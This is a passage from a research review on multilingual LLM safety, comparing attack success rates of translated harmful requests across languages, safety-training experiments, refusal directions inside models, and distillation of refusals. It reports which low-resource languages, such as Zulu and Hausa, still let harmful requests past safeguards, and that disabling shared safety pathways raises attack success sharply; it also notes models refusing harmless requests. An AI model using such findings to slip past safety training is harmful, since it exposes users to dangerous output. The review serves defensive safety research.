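| Study | Model | Before | English only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
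| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | unclear | 23.39% | 8.29% |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Gemma 2 9B | 10.93% | 23.49% | 1.59% |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Qwen3 8B | 19.86% | 21.72% | 8.75% |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.47% | 10.98% | 2.22% |

Qwen's starting point in the second row is unclear because Miao and colleagues may have swapped two numbers. In this comparison, they report 15.17% on MultiJail and 22.79% on AdvBench-x, another translated collection, for the untrained model. Elsewhere in their paper, Qwen does much worse on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x. English-only training made Qwen less safe on MultiJail if the numbers are right, but changed almost nothing if they are swapped. Either way, the English-only copy was far less safe than the copy also trained on translations.

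English-only training also helped in some cases. In the same experiment, it lowered Qwen's rate on AdvBench-x to 5.88%, an improvement whichever starting figure is correct. Gemma's improvement on MultiJail with English alone was more than four-fifths of its improvement with English and the other languages combined. English-only training also cut Llama's rate by about two-thirds.

The two results for Gemma are hard to reconcile. English-only training cut its attack success rate by more than two-thirds in one study but more than doubled it in *Who Transfers Safety?*, which found an even larger increase on AdvBench-x, from 7.77% to 42.88%. The studies share two authors and used the same model and similar methods, but they chose which parameters to train in different ways. The effect of English-only data therefore seems to depend heavily on how the training is done, perhaps as much as on the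 model. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that English-only training of selected neurons made models that handle both images and text safer in other languages too.

Adding other languages had a more consistent effect. The copy with translations was safer than the English-only copy in all five rows of the table and all five matching comparisons on AdvBench-x. Here too, the mixed data contained more examples, so the number of languages and the amount of data changed together. But the extra examples were translations of the same requests and added no new kinds of harm, so it is more likely that the languages themselves helped.

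This differs from the RefusEU result for the 8B model, where adding languages brought no clear benefit. That model may already have handled Polish and Czech well enough for refusals learned in English to carry over, while Bengali is further from English and has less text. This is only a guess, because the training methods and test requests also differed. RefusEU has no languages like Bengali, and these two studies have no 70B model, so the experiments don't show how well English-only safety data works for a large model in such languages.

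## Training experiments: how many languages, and what happens to those left out

Developers who extend safety training beyond English have to choose how many languages to add. Researchers can study this by training copies of a model on more and more languages to see when the gains stop, or by training a model on one fixed set and testing it in languages outside that set.

### From two languages to twelve

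In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained guard models on safety data in 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages. They trained each model from Llama-3.1-8B to label requests and answers as safe or harmful. The table gives harmful-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. A model gets a high score only if it catches most of the harmful texts and most of the texts it flags are harmful. Each score is an average over 17 languages, either on the team's own test set or on PolyGuardPrompts, a collection from another team.

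| Training languages | Added at this step | Own test, requests | Own test, answers | PolyGuardPrompts, requests | PolyGuardPrompts, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | English, Hindi | 79.13 | 80.40 | 70.71 | 68.10 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese | 84.30 | 84.20 | 78.59 | 73.33 |
| 6 | Spanish, Chinese | 84.79 | 83.89 | 78.66 | 71.56 |
| 9 | German, French, Thai | 84.95 | 85.25 | 79.00 | 73.12 |
| 12 | Italian, Korean, Dutch | 85.34 | 84.68 | 79.04 | 73.16 |

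Going from two languages to four raised every score by about 4 to 8 points, but going from four to twelve raised none by more than about one point, and one score fell slightly.

Guard models trained only on English do worse still, at least at judging requests. NVIDIA's earlier English guard model scored 63.92 on the team's own test requests in nine languages, while a model built from the same base but also trained on translations of the English data scored 84.84. The gap was smaller for judging answers, at 78.96 against 85.46.

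Joshi and colleagues conclude that a moderately varied set of languages is enough, and they chose nine for their final model. Their averages support this conclusion, even though they combine languages that were in the training data with languages that weren't. Going from four training languages to twelve added eight of the 17 test languages to the training data, but the average score on the team's own requests rose by only 1.04 points. Even if those eight languages accounted for the whole gain, they improved by only about 2 points each on average, so for languages like these, being in the training data made little difference.

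The test sets cover fairly easy languages, though. They include Czech, Danish and Hebrew, but no African language and none with very little text, so the results after four languages are no evidence about Yoruba or Zulu. The team also tried only one set of languages at each size, so the big gain that came with Arabic and Japanese may be due more to those two languages than to the total number. That step probably added examples too, since the nine-language dataset has about 43,000 per language. More data can't fully explain the gain, however, because the later steps also added data and brought little improvement.

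A chat model may need more languages than a guard model. A guard model only has to choose a label, and the labels are the same in every language. A chat model has to recognise the harm, write a refusal that the user can read, and still answer harmless requests properly. The larger Llama model in the RefusEU experiments kept getting safer in low-resource languages as the number of training languages rose to twelve, but the last six added were the low-resource languages themselves.

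### Four languages in training and six outside it

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them in those four languages and six others. Their method relies on the models already refusing fairly well in English.

The method uses two copies of the same model, called the student and the teacher. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same request along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and reply in Bengali, which makes a refusal more likely. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. It gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs, because these tend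 to determine whether the answer is a refusal. The developer needs translated requests, but nobody has to write refusals in any language.

The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail in the six languages outside the training data. It compares self-distillation with ordinary SFT on safe answers that GPT-4o wrote in the four training languages. Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successful attacks, even though such answers are useless to an attacker.

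| Language outside the data | Llama-3-8B, before | After SFT | After self-distillation | Qwen3-8B, before | After SFT | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 13.3% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Swahili | 69.5% | 50.8% | 6.0% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 63.8% |
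| Javanese | 39.4% | 6.4% | 11.1% | 19.7% | 35.9% | 17.5% |

In Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, both methods reduced both models' rates to about 6% or less. Results varied much more in Swahili and Javanese. After SFT, Llama's rate was still 50.8% in Swahili, and Qwen's rate in Javanese had risen. Self-distillation cut Llama's rate in Swahili to 6.0%, or to 4.1% when the student rather than the teacher wrote the practice answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a second collection of harmful requests, the version of self-distillation in the table cut Llama's rate in Swahili from 65.2% to 3.2%.

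Training on the same four languages could therefore leave Swahili speakers well protected or hardly protected, depending on the method. The results for the older Llama-2-7B were even more extreme. After SFT, its attack success rate rose from 51.4% to 95.9% in Thai and from 32.1% to 94.9% in Swahili, but fell from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali, which was in the data. Self-distillation lowered the rate in all three languages.

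SFT badly damaged the Llama models here. Llama-3-8B's score on a multilingual multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%, worse than guessing among four options. With self-distillation, it fell only to 46.6%. A gentler SFT run might have harmed the model less and protected more languages.

Invalid answers account for 57.1 points of Qwen's 63.8% rate in Swahili, and unsafe answers account for the other 6.7. Qin and colleagues attribute the invalid answers to Qwen's weak Swahili, and report that its reasoning in English was safe even when its Swahili answer was unusable.

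The teacher's extra language doesn't have to be English. For Qwen, Chinese worked nearly as well, with an average attack success rate of 10.7% over the ten languages compared with 9.9% for English. All these results come from the same four training languages, so they don't show whether two would have been enough or whether eight would have helped more in Javanese. The tests of general ability covered knowledge and arithmetic, so they wouldn't show whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

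### Forty-three languages in training and sixteen held out

Neuwinger and colleagues ran a much wider test with MSafeTemp, their safety data in English and 43 other languages. They trained three released chat models on it, using SFT followed by DPO, then tested them on HarmBench requests translated into those 43 other languages and 16 held-out ones: Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Georgian, Hausa, Icelandic, Irish, Luxembourgish, Maltese, Nepali, Urdu, Welsh and Zulu. The training requests came from WildGuardMix, so the HarmBench requests were new to the models in both groups of languages.

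| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

On average, safety improved nearly as much in the held-out languages as in the trained ones. Apertus's attack success rate fell by almost 90% in the trained languages and almost 80% in the held-out ones, while Llama's ended at the same level in both groups. The trained Apertus gave harmful answers to 0.1% of localized requests in either group. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that training on the data produces refusals that transfer across languages.

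The new data is unlikely to have improved Apertus mainly by strengthening existing refusals, though this was possible because all three models had already been through some safety tuning. The team also applied the same SFT to the pretrained version of Apertus, which had no earlier safety tuning. Its rate across all 60 languages was 3.3%, compared with 3.0% for the released chat model after SFT.

Every model in the experiment was trained on safety data in the same 44 languages, and there was no otherwise identical model trained on, say, ten. The experiment therefore does not show that the held-out languages needed safety data in as many as 44 others.

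Another of the team's tests suggests that fewer languages might be enough. They ran MultiJail on a public Llama model trained on RefusEU, whose safety data is all in European languages. Its average attack success rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 0.0%, compared with 4.3% for Meta's own version and 1.7% for the copy trained on MSafeTemp. But the RefusEU model may refuse more requests of every kind, since its safety data includes no harmless requests.

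### Zulu and Hausa

Apertus's average rate of harmful answers in the held-out languages was 2.3%, but the rate varied widely by language. Zulu ended at 9.7%, more than three-quarters of its original rate, and Hausa at 6.9%. Together they account for almost half of the remaining harmful answers in the held-out languages. Zulu's rate matters more than the average to someone looking for a way past the safeguards. The other 14 languages averaged 1.4%, with none above 2.1%, so they ended up about as safe as the trained languages, which were all at 1.7% or below.

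The next table compares them with the three African languages in the training data. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after training, and the last row averages the per-language results.

| Language | In the safety data | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
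| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |
| Other 14 held-out languages | No | 10.9% → 1.4% | 14.7% → 3.2% | 15.8% → 1.7% |

Before safety training, Apertus was much less safe in Yoruba and Amharic than in Zulu and Hausa, but afterward it was much safer in Yoruba and Amharic. This is the experiment's best evidence for adding low-resource languages to the safety data. The model learned from Yoruba examples to refuse in Yoruba about as well as in French (1.1%). Learning to refuse in 44 other languages made only a small difference in Zulu, which had no examples in the training data.

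The fall in Yoruba and Amharic is probably smaller than it looks. In an earlier run that counted every reply, the same untrained Apertus model had rates of only 9.6% in Yoruba and 4.9% in Amharic. The later run left out degenerate replies, such as endless repetition. Most of the untrained model's Amharic replies were therefore probably unusable, and the 31.8% rate covers only the rest. The final rates are a safer basis for comparison with Zulu and Hausa, though they also leave out degenerate replies.

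Any explanation of why Zulu and Hausa did so badly is conjecture. The results fit poorly with the idea that safety spreads only to languages related to those in the data. Zulu did badly even though its relative Swahili was in the data, while Basque and Georgian, which have no relatives there, ended at 1.7% and 1.3%.

It seems more likely that Apertus is weaker in Zulu and Hausa than in Basque. It may be good enough in them to produce something harmful, but not good enough to connect a request with the refusals it learned in other languages. Consistent with this guess, Apertus refused none of the harmless requests in Zulu or Hausa after training, compared with an average of 6.3% across all the languages, as if the refusal training had hardly affected its responses in these two.

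Apertus's result on localized requests in Hausa doesn't fit either. Its attack success rate fell from 17.0% to 0.0%, so some of the training must have carried over to Hausa. Perhaps the name of a local extremist group makes a harmful request easier to recognise. MSafeTemp has no localized requests in Zulu, so it can't be used to check whether the same thing happened in that language.

The pattern is milder in Llama. Its rate in Zulu fell by about three-quarters to 6.4%, still the highest of the 59 languages. Hausa, also held out, ended at 3.6%, the same as Amharic and lower than Estonian (4.3%) and Finnish (4.1%), all three of which were in the training data. The other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.7%, slightly less than the 2.0% for the trained ones. Holding a language out therefore clearly seems to have hurt Llama's results only in Zulu.

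Olmo doesn't follow the pattern. Its attack success rate in Zulu ended at 3.2%, exactly the average for the other 14 held-out languages. The highest final rate in a held-out language was 7.5%, in Nepali, but the related language Hindi ended at 8.2% even though it was in the safety data. In Amharic, which was also in the safety data, the rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. On these figures, safety data in a language doesn't guarantee that a model becomes safer in it.

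However, the Amharic figure may rest on very few answers. Neuwinger and colleagues note that the trained Olmo's average includes a language with fewer than 30 usable answers, but they don't name it. If it is Amharic, the 23.1% rate must be 3 harmful answers out of 13 or 6 out of 26. Olmo's main problem in Amharic would then be that it had almost stopped giving usable answers, rather than that it had become much more willing to help with harmful requests. Without Amharic, Olmo's average for the trained languages would be about 2.3% instead of 2.8%.

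Even for Apertus, comparing Yoruba with Zulu can't isolate the effect of the safety data, because the two languages differ in many other ways. A better test would train a second copy with Zulu and Hausa in the data and Yoruba and Amharic held out. If Zulu's rate then fell to about 1% and Yoruba's stayed high, the missing examples would be the likely cause. If Zulu's rate stayed near 10%, the cause would more likely be Apertus's weak Zulu overall, and adding ordinary Zulu text to the pretraining data might help more than adding more refusals.

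## Evidence from inside models: why refusals carry over to some languages and not others

The two possible explanations for Zulu apply to other languages too. A model may be too weak in a language to detect harmful requests in it, or it may detect the harm but fail to connect it with the refusals it learned in other languages.

Refusal examples in a language will do little if the model understands that language poorly. If the problem is instead a weak link to refusal, a small number of examples should help a lot, and they might not even have to be in that language.

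The model's answers often look the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell the two apart by measuring what happens inside the model. This requires access to the weights, so the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The measurements also don't cover guard models, whose failures the Frontier Model Forum lists as another possible cause of weaker safety outside English.

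### How researchers find a refusal direction

A language model processes a request in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list. Researchers usually look at the activation at the end of the request, after the model has processed all of it but before it starts to answer.

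To find a refusal direction, they run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model and record the activations at the same layer. They then average each set and subtract one average from the other:

r = (1/n) Σ h(x) − (1/m) Σ h(y)

Here h is the activation for a request, x runs over the n harmful requests, and y runs over the m harmless ones. The result, r, is the refusal direction. Researchers can score a new request by how far its activation lies along r. Adding r to the activations while the model is running makes it refuse more often, which shows that r helps cause refusals.

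With two numbers in each activation instead of thousands, the averages might look like this:

| Language | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Language B | (2, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 0) |

The first number depends on whether the request is harmful, and the second depends on the language. The difference between harmful and harmless requests points the same way in both languages, so they share a refusal direction. If individual requests stay close to these averages, harmful and harmless ones are easy to tell apart in both languages. But if the model refuses only when the first number is above 3, it will refuse harmful requests in English and answer them in language B. Refusals may therefore fail to carry over even when the languages share a refusal direction and the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

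### How far languages share the direction

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed refusal directions from requests in English and machine translations into 13 other languages. The directions were nearly parallel, and those from English, German, Chinese and Thai each influenced refusals in the other languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, and to zero in most other languages.

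A shared direction could explain why safety training in English alone sometimes works in other languages, since it would strengthen a direction the model also uses for those languages. Li and colleagues found a similar explanation for their toxicity results. The same neurons (individual units of the network) responded to toxic text in several languages, and training on English examples reduced their activity in all of them. Toxicity fell most in languages where the model's internal representations of sentences closely matched those of their English translations.

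Miao and colleagues looked for safety pathways, which are links between neurons in neighbouring layers that matter when the model refuses a harmful request but not when it answers an ordinary one. The model was safer in languages whose pathways overlapped more with the English ones. When the team interfered with the shared links in Qwen3-8B, the average success rate of attacks on AdvBench-x rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Interfering with the same number of random links changed almost nothing.

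This is good evidence that the shared links matter for refusals, but weaker evidence about why some languages have fewer of them. A model would probably have few of these links for a language if it handles the language poorly, or if it handles the language well but hasn't connected it to refusal.

Wang and colleagues studied only one language with very little text available, Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, but the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it at the layer used for English. With the English direction added, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

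The effect also depended on the source language. Directions from English and Belarusian generally had a strong influence on refusals in the other languages, although the Belarusian one had little effect in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably influence refusals in any language. This seems right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, since Ivanova's figures imply that the Tajik direction had 63% of its maximum possible effect in Belarusian and 30% in English.

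The poor results for Bashkir and Tajik as source languages may partly reflect how researchers compute the refusal direction. Qwen refused only about 12% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik, so there was little refusal behaviour to compute a direction from. The result doesn't show that Bashkir would be a poor choice for safety data, because training on Bashkir refusals would change how often the model refuses in Bashkir.

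Comparing languages at a single layer can also miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the model. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal resembled it most at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25.

### The African languages with little of the English signal

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports much less sharing in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in the difference between harmful and harmless requests in another language. By this measure, language B in the two-number example above keeps 50% of the English signal, because its difference points the same way but is half as long.

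The share for translated requests was below 10% in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In six of the 12, the share was slightly negative, so harmful requests moved the activations a little in the opposite direction from English. These figures all come from layer 16, so they could miss signals at other layers, as in Bashkir.

The team also compared translated requests with versions that native speakers had localized. The two versions shifted the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996 (1 means identical directions). Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal.

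The similarity alone doesn't establish that, because the localized requests were rewrites of the translated ones and the team subtracted the same average for harmless requests from both. The results could therefore be similar even if the model had picked up little more than the language and the general topic.

The team's native speakers also saw many signs of weak understanding. They rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages, and several models repeated the prompt or produced corrupted script in Amharic. But Mistral wrote a coherent Swahili answer that helped with a harmful request. That answer is better evidence of a weak link to refusal than the similarity scores, though it is only one example.

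### Whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones

Measures of separation are more direct evidence of whether a model recognises harm. Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score, as did Ivanova. The score is higher when the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two tight groups that are far apart. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, whether its answers were harmful or useless.

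| Study and model | Language | Separation | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| | Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| | Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| | German | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Ivanova, Qwen2.5-14B | English | 0.36 | 4.9% |
| | Belarusian | 0.17 | 24.7% |
| | Yoruba | 0.09 | 61.5% |
| | Tajik | 0.07 | 92.0% |
| | Bashkir | 0.05 | 87.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation is a key reason harmful requests get through in other languages. Ivanova's results fit this conclusion well. In Llama, however, Yoruba had better separation than German but a far higher failure rate, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. Poor separation, at least by this measure, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

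*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) used a different measure. It compared each harmful request's distance from harmless requests in English with the same distance in other languages, and found that the difference correlated strongly with attack success. Using this difference as a training signal brought attack success in low-resource languages close to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This makes it more plausible that separation matters, although any effective safety training might improve both separation and refusals.

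The best evidence for a weak link to refusal comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), a study of three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

The team scored each request along a direction computed only from high-resource languages. It calculated the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. In low-resource languages, harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones but often not high enough to trigger a refusal, as in language B.

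### Harmless requests that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this test was too easy. For harmless requests, Aziz and colleagues used ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones, so a model could tell them apart by topic or wording without recognising harm. A harder test includes harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

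Balani and Panda trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for English requests, then applied it to other languages without further training. The table gives AUC scores for obviously harmless requests and for requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, obvious | Qwen2.5-7B, similar | Aya Expanse 8B, obvious | Aya Expanse 8B, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
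| Vietnamese | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The classifier does fine on the easy test, even in Amharic. On the harder one, it is barely better than guessing in Amharic and much worse in Telugu and Swahili than in English. The results of Aziz and colleagues therefore don't show that models recognise harm in these languages as well as they do in English.

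Bad translation is one possible cause of the drop. To check, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same translation quality scores, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This check could still miss the errors that matter most here, which are those that make a harmless request sound harmful. If "kill a process" becomes "murder a process" in Telugu and comes back as "kill a process", the translation looks perfect.

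Another possible cause is how the model splits text into tokens. In Qwen, Telugu took about eight tokens for each English word, which might weaken the signal by the end of the request. But Hindi's AUC fell far less than Amharic's, even though the two languages took about the same number of tokens.

The classifier might also be applied at the wrong layer for Amharic. It was trained on English at a single layer, and Ivanova's results suggest that the signal can be at a different layer in other languages. A low score shows that the model doesn't represent harm in Amharic as it does in English at that layer, but it may still represent it in some other way. Training a classifier on Amharic examples at several layers would help show whether it does.

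*Minionese* (2026), a study of three models, found some support for both explanations. Harmful and harmless requests became harder to separate as the amount of text in a language fell. But except in the languages with the least text, the models still encoded harm clearly and often did not refuse. In a few cases in the languages with the least text, the models did not detect the harm at all.

### Reward models that guess

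A reward model's accuracy is another sign of whether a model understands harm in a language. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model that was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but did no better than chance in low-resource ones.

This result is central to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (2026), in which Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues argue that reward models guess at random in low-resource languages because there is too little pretraining data, and that safety training after pretraining is therefore "structurally ineffective" in those languages. Their ICML 2026 slides also report reward model accuracy of 49% to 50%, which is about chance.

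The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. The 49% to 50% range matches the scores of two versions of the reward model that Shen and colleagues trained (49.4% and 49.9%). That model wasn't very good in high-resource languages either. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from this one study and needs independent replication.

Newer reward models seem to do better. *CroCo* (2026) found that a recent one could tell good answers from poor ones on a benchmark in 23 languages other than English, though this may not hold for languages with as little text as Kamba. But *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that automatic evaluators, including reward models, tend to give higher scores in lower-resource languages. A reward model could therefore rank two Swahili answers correctly and still overrate both compared with English answers.

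Even if reward models were no better than chance in a language, that would only rule out training methods that depend on them. Neuwinger and colleagues made Apertus much safer in Yoruba using SFT and DPO, which don't need a reward model. Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training after pretraining can't work in low-resource languages.

A dialect experiment by Lucas and colleagues also fits a weak link better than weak understanding. They tested 20 guard models on harmful content in 50 English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and almost closed the gap. The team stresses that harmful content in six dialects still got past the guard models about 6 percentage points more often. But if the models already understood most of the dialects through English, one would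 expect added examples to produce such a large improvement.

### Which explanation fits which languages

Training results test the two explanations more directly than measurements of activations do, because both explanations predict the effect of safety data. The weak-understanding explanation fits the Llama 2 experiment, where safety data in languages such as Igbo and Kamba helped little. It also fits results for Amharic in several models. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of harmful requests in African languages, found that models often failed to engage with a request at all, and that this happened much more often in Amharic than in Hausa, which has a similar amount of text.

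For other languages, adding a little data or training a small part of the model has worked well, as we would expect if the link were weak. When Miao and colleagues trained only the parameters in Gemma 2 9B's safety pathways, the success rate of attacks on MultiJail fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili. They also describe a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly in a language but failed to refuse a harmful request in the same language.

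Other training methods rely on representations that a model already shares across languages. *LASA* applies safety training to middle layers, where activations depend more on meaning than on language, and reports that the average attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* trains a model to represent the same request more similarly in different languages. Both approaches should work best in languages the model already understands.

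Aziz and colleagues adjusted refusals without changing the model's weights. They built a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, then strengthens the refusal signal for requests it labels harmful and weakens it for the others. In their tests, one or two harmful and harmless examples in a language were often enough to improve the classifier.

With 32 examples of each kind, the models refused harmful requests 54.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones in the six low-resource languages. Without the classifier, the difference was about 34 points. The models still answered some harmful requests after the team strengthened the signal.

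In some models, these examples also helped with other languages. Gemma's classifier did almost as well in a low-resource language when its extra examples came from a different low-resource language instead of the same one, averaging an F1 score of 0.91 either way. With Llama, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.63. A developer using Gemma might therefore not need examples in every low-resource language, while one using Llama would have more reason to collect them. Ordinary safety tuning may not follow the same pattern, since it changes the model itself.

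The same language can have both problems. Swahili is probably an example, because the models seem to recognise blunt harmful requests in it but not to reliably distinguish subtler ones from harmless requests with similar wording. If so, a small amount of Swahili safety data should greatly reduce harmful answers to blunt requests, but it might also make the models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. More refusal examples wouldn't fix that. The models would probably need more ordinary Swahili text or many pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests.

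## Making safety data for languages with little text, and what it costs

Developers usually have to create most kinds of safety data for languages with little text, such as pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests in Swahili. The web has small amounts of ordinary text in these languages, but people don't post harmful requests in Yoruba together with good refusals.

### Why the data is scarce

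Native speakers write the most natural examples, but recruiting them takes a long time even when the work is pleasant. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, describe a year-long project in which 2,997 people from 110 countries produced about 204,000 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages, an average of about 68 pairs per person and 3,100 per language. These were ordinary requests, while safety data also requires people who can judge what is dangerous and are willing to read it.

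Neuwinger and colleagues had trouble finding experts to check MSafeTemp, their safety data. Participants had to be native or fluent speakers with professional experience in safety work, and they were not paid. The team prepared a form for each of 60 languages and got back 15 completed forms, in 11 languages. Each person had to rate only 40 requests, far less work than writing thousands.

Machine translation is cheap, but it can remove the harm from a request. If a slang word for a drug is translated literally, the request may become a harmless question about snow, and a model trained to refuse it learns to refuse harmless questions. Lemofouet and colleagues report that LionGuard 2, a guard model for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added naively translated training data.

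Large language models often translate better than older systems, but those with strong safety training tend to refuse to translate harmful requests.

### Copying refusals from another model

Safety data needs a good answer to each harmful request. Developers can get these answers through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers.

Aya 101, which Üstün and colleagues trained to follow instructions in 101 languages, is an early multilingual example. Before safety training, it gave harmful answers to 89% to 90% of harmful requests in English, Arabic and Hindi, according to human raters. The team used an early version of Aya itself as the teacher, not a stronger model, and instructed it to check each request for harm and decline harmful ones. With such an instruction, Aya rejected 88% of harmful requests on average.

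Leaving the instruction in place would probably have made the model refuse harmless requests too. The team instead collected the teacher's refusals and trained Aya on them without the instruction. They used 1,360 harmful requests per language and relied on machine translation for most languages. The share of harmful answers in English, Arabic and Hindi fell to between 4% and 11%. In a wider test of 11 languages, judged by GPT-4, Aya's average was 5%, compared with 12% for the teacher.

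Scores on general tests fell modestly, by 0.2 to 3.2 points, and raters found the refusals repetitive and very apologetic. But the safety test covered only 11 of the 101 languages, and the team checked for refusals of harmless requests only by reading some answers in English and Turkish.

Distillation can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1-mini answer roughly 28,000 harmful or sensitive requests in ten languages. They trained three released chat models on the answers and tested them on MultiJail. The table shows the share of test requests that got an unsafe answer.

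| Model | Before | After training on all the teacher's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the requests, but all three students became less safe. Llama's change was within the normal variation between training runs. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, one of them by less than a point.

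Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the teacher's more nuanced answers. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini condemned him but also discussed policies that some people might see as beneficial. A judge model classed 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals, 33% as borderline answers of this kind, and 10% as neither. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training and cut Gemma's increase by more than half.

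The borderline answers may not be the only cause of the problem, because the filter also removed the "neither" group, which could include answers that complied with a harmful request. The study also didn't measure over-refusal, so a model trained only on simple refusals may have become safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

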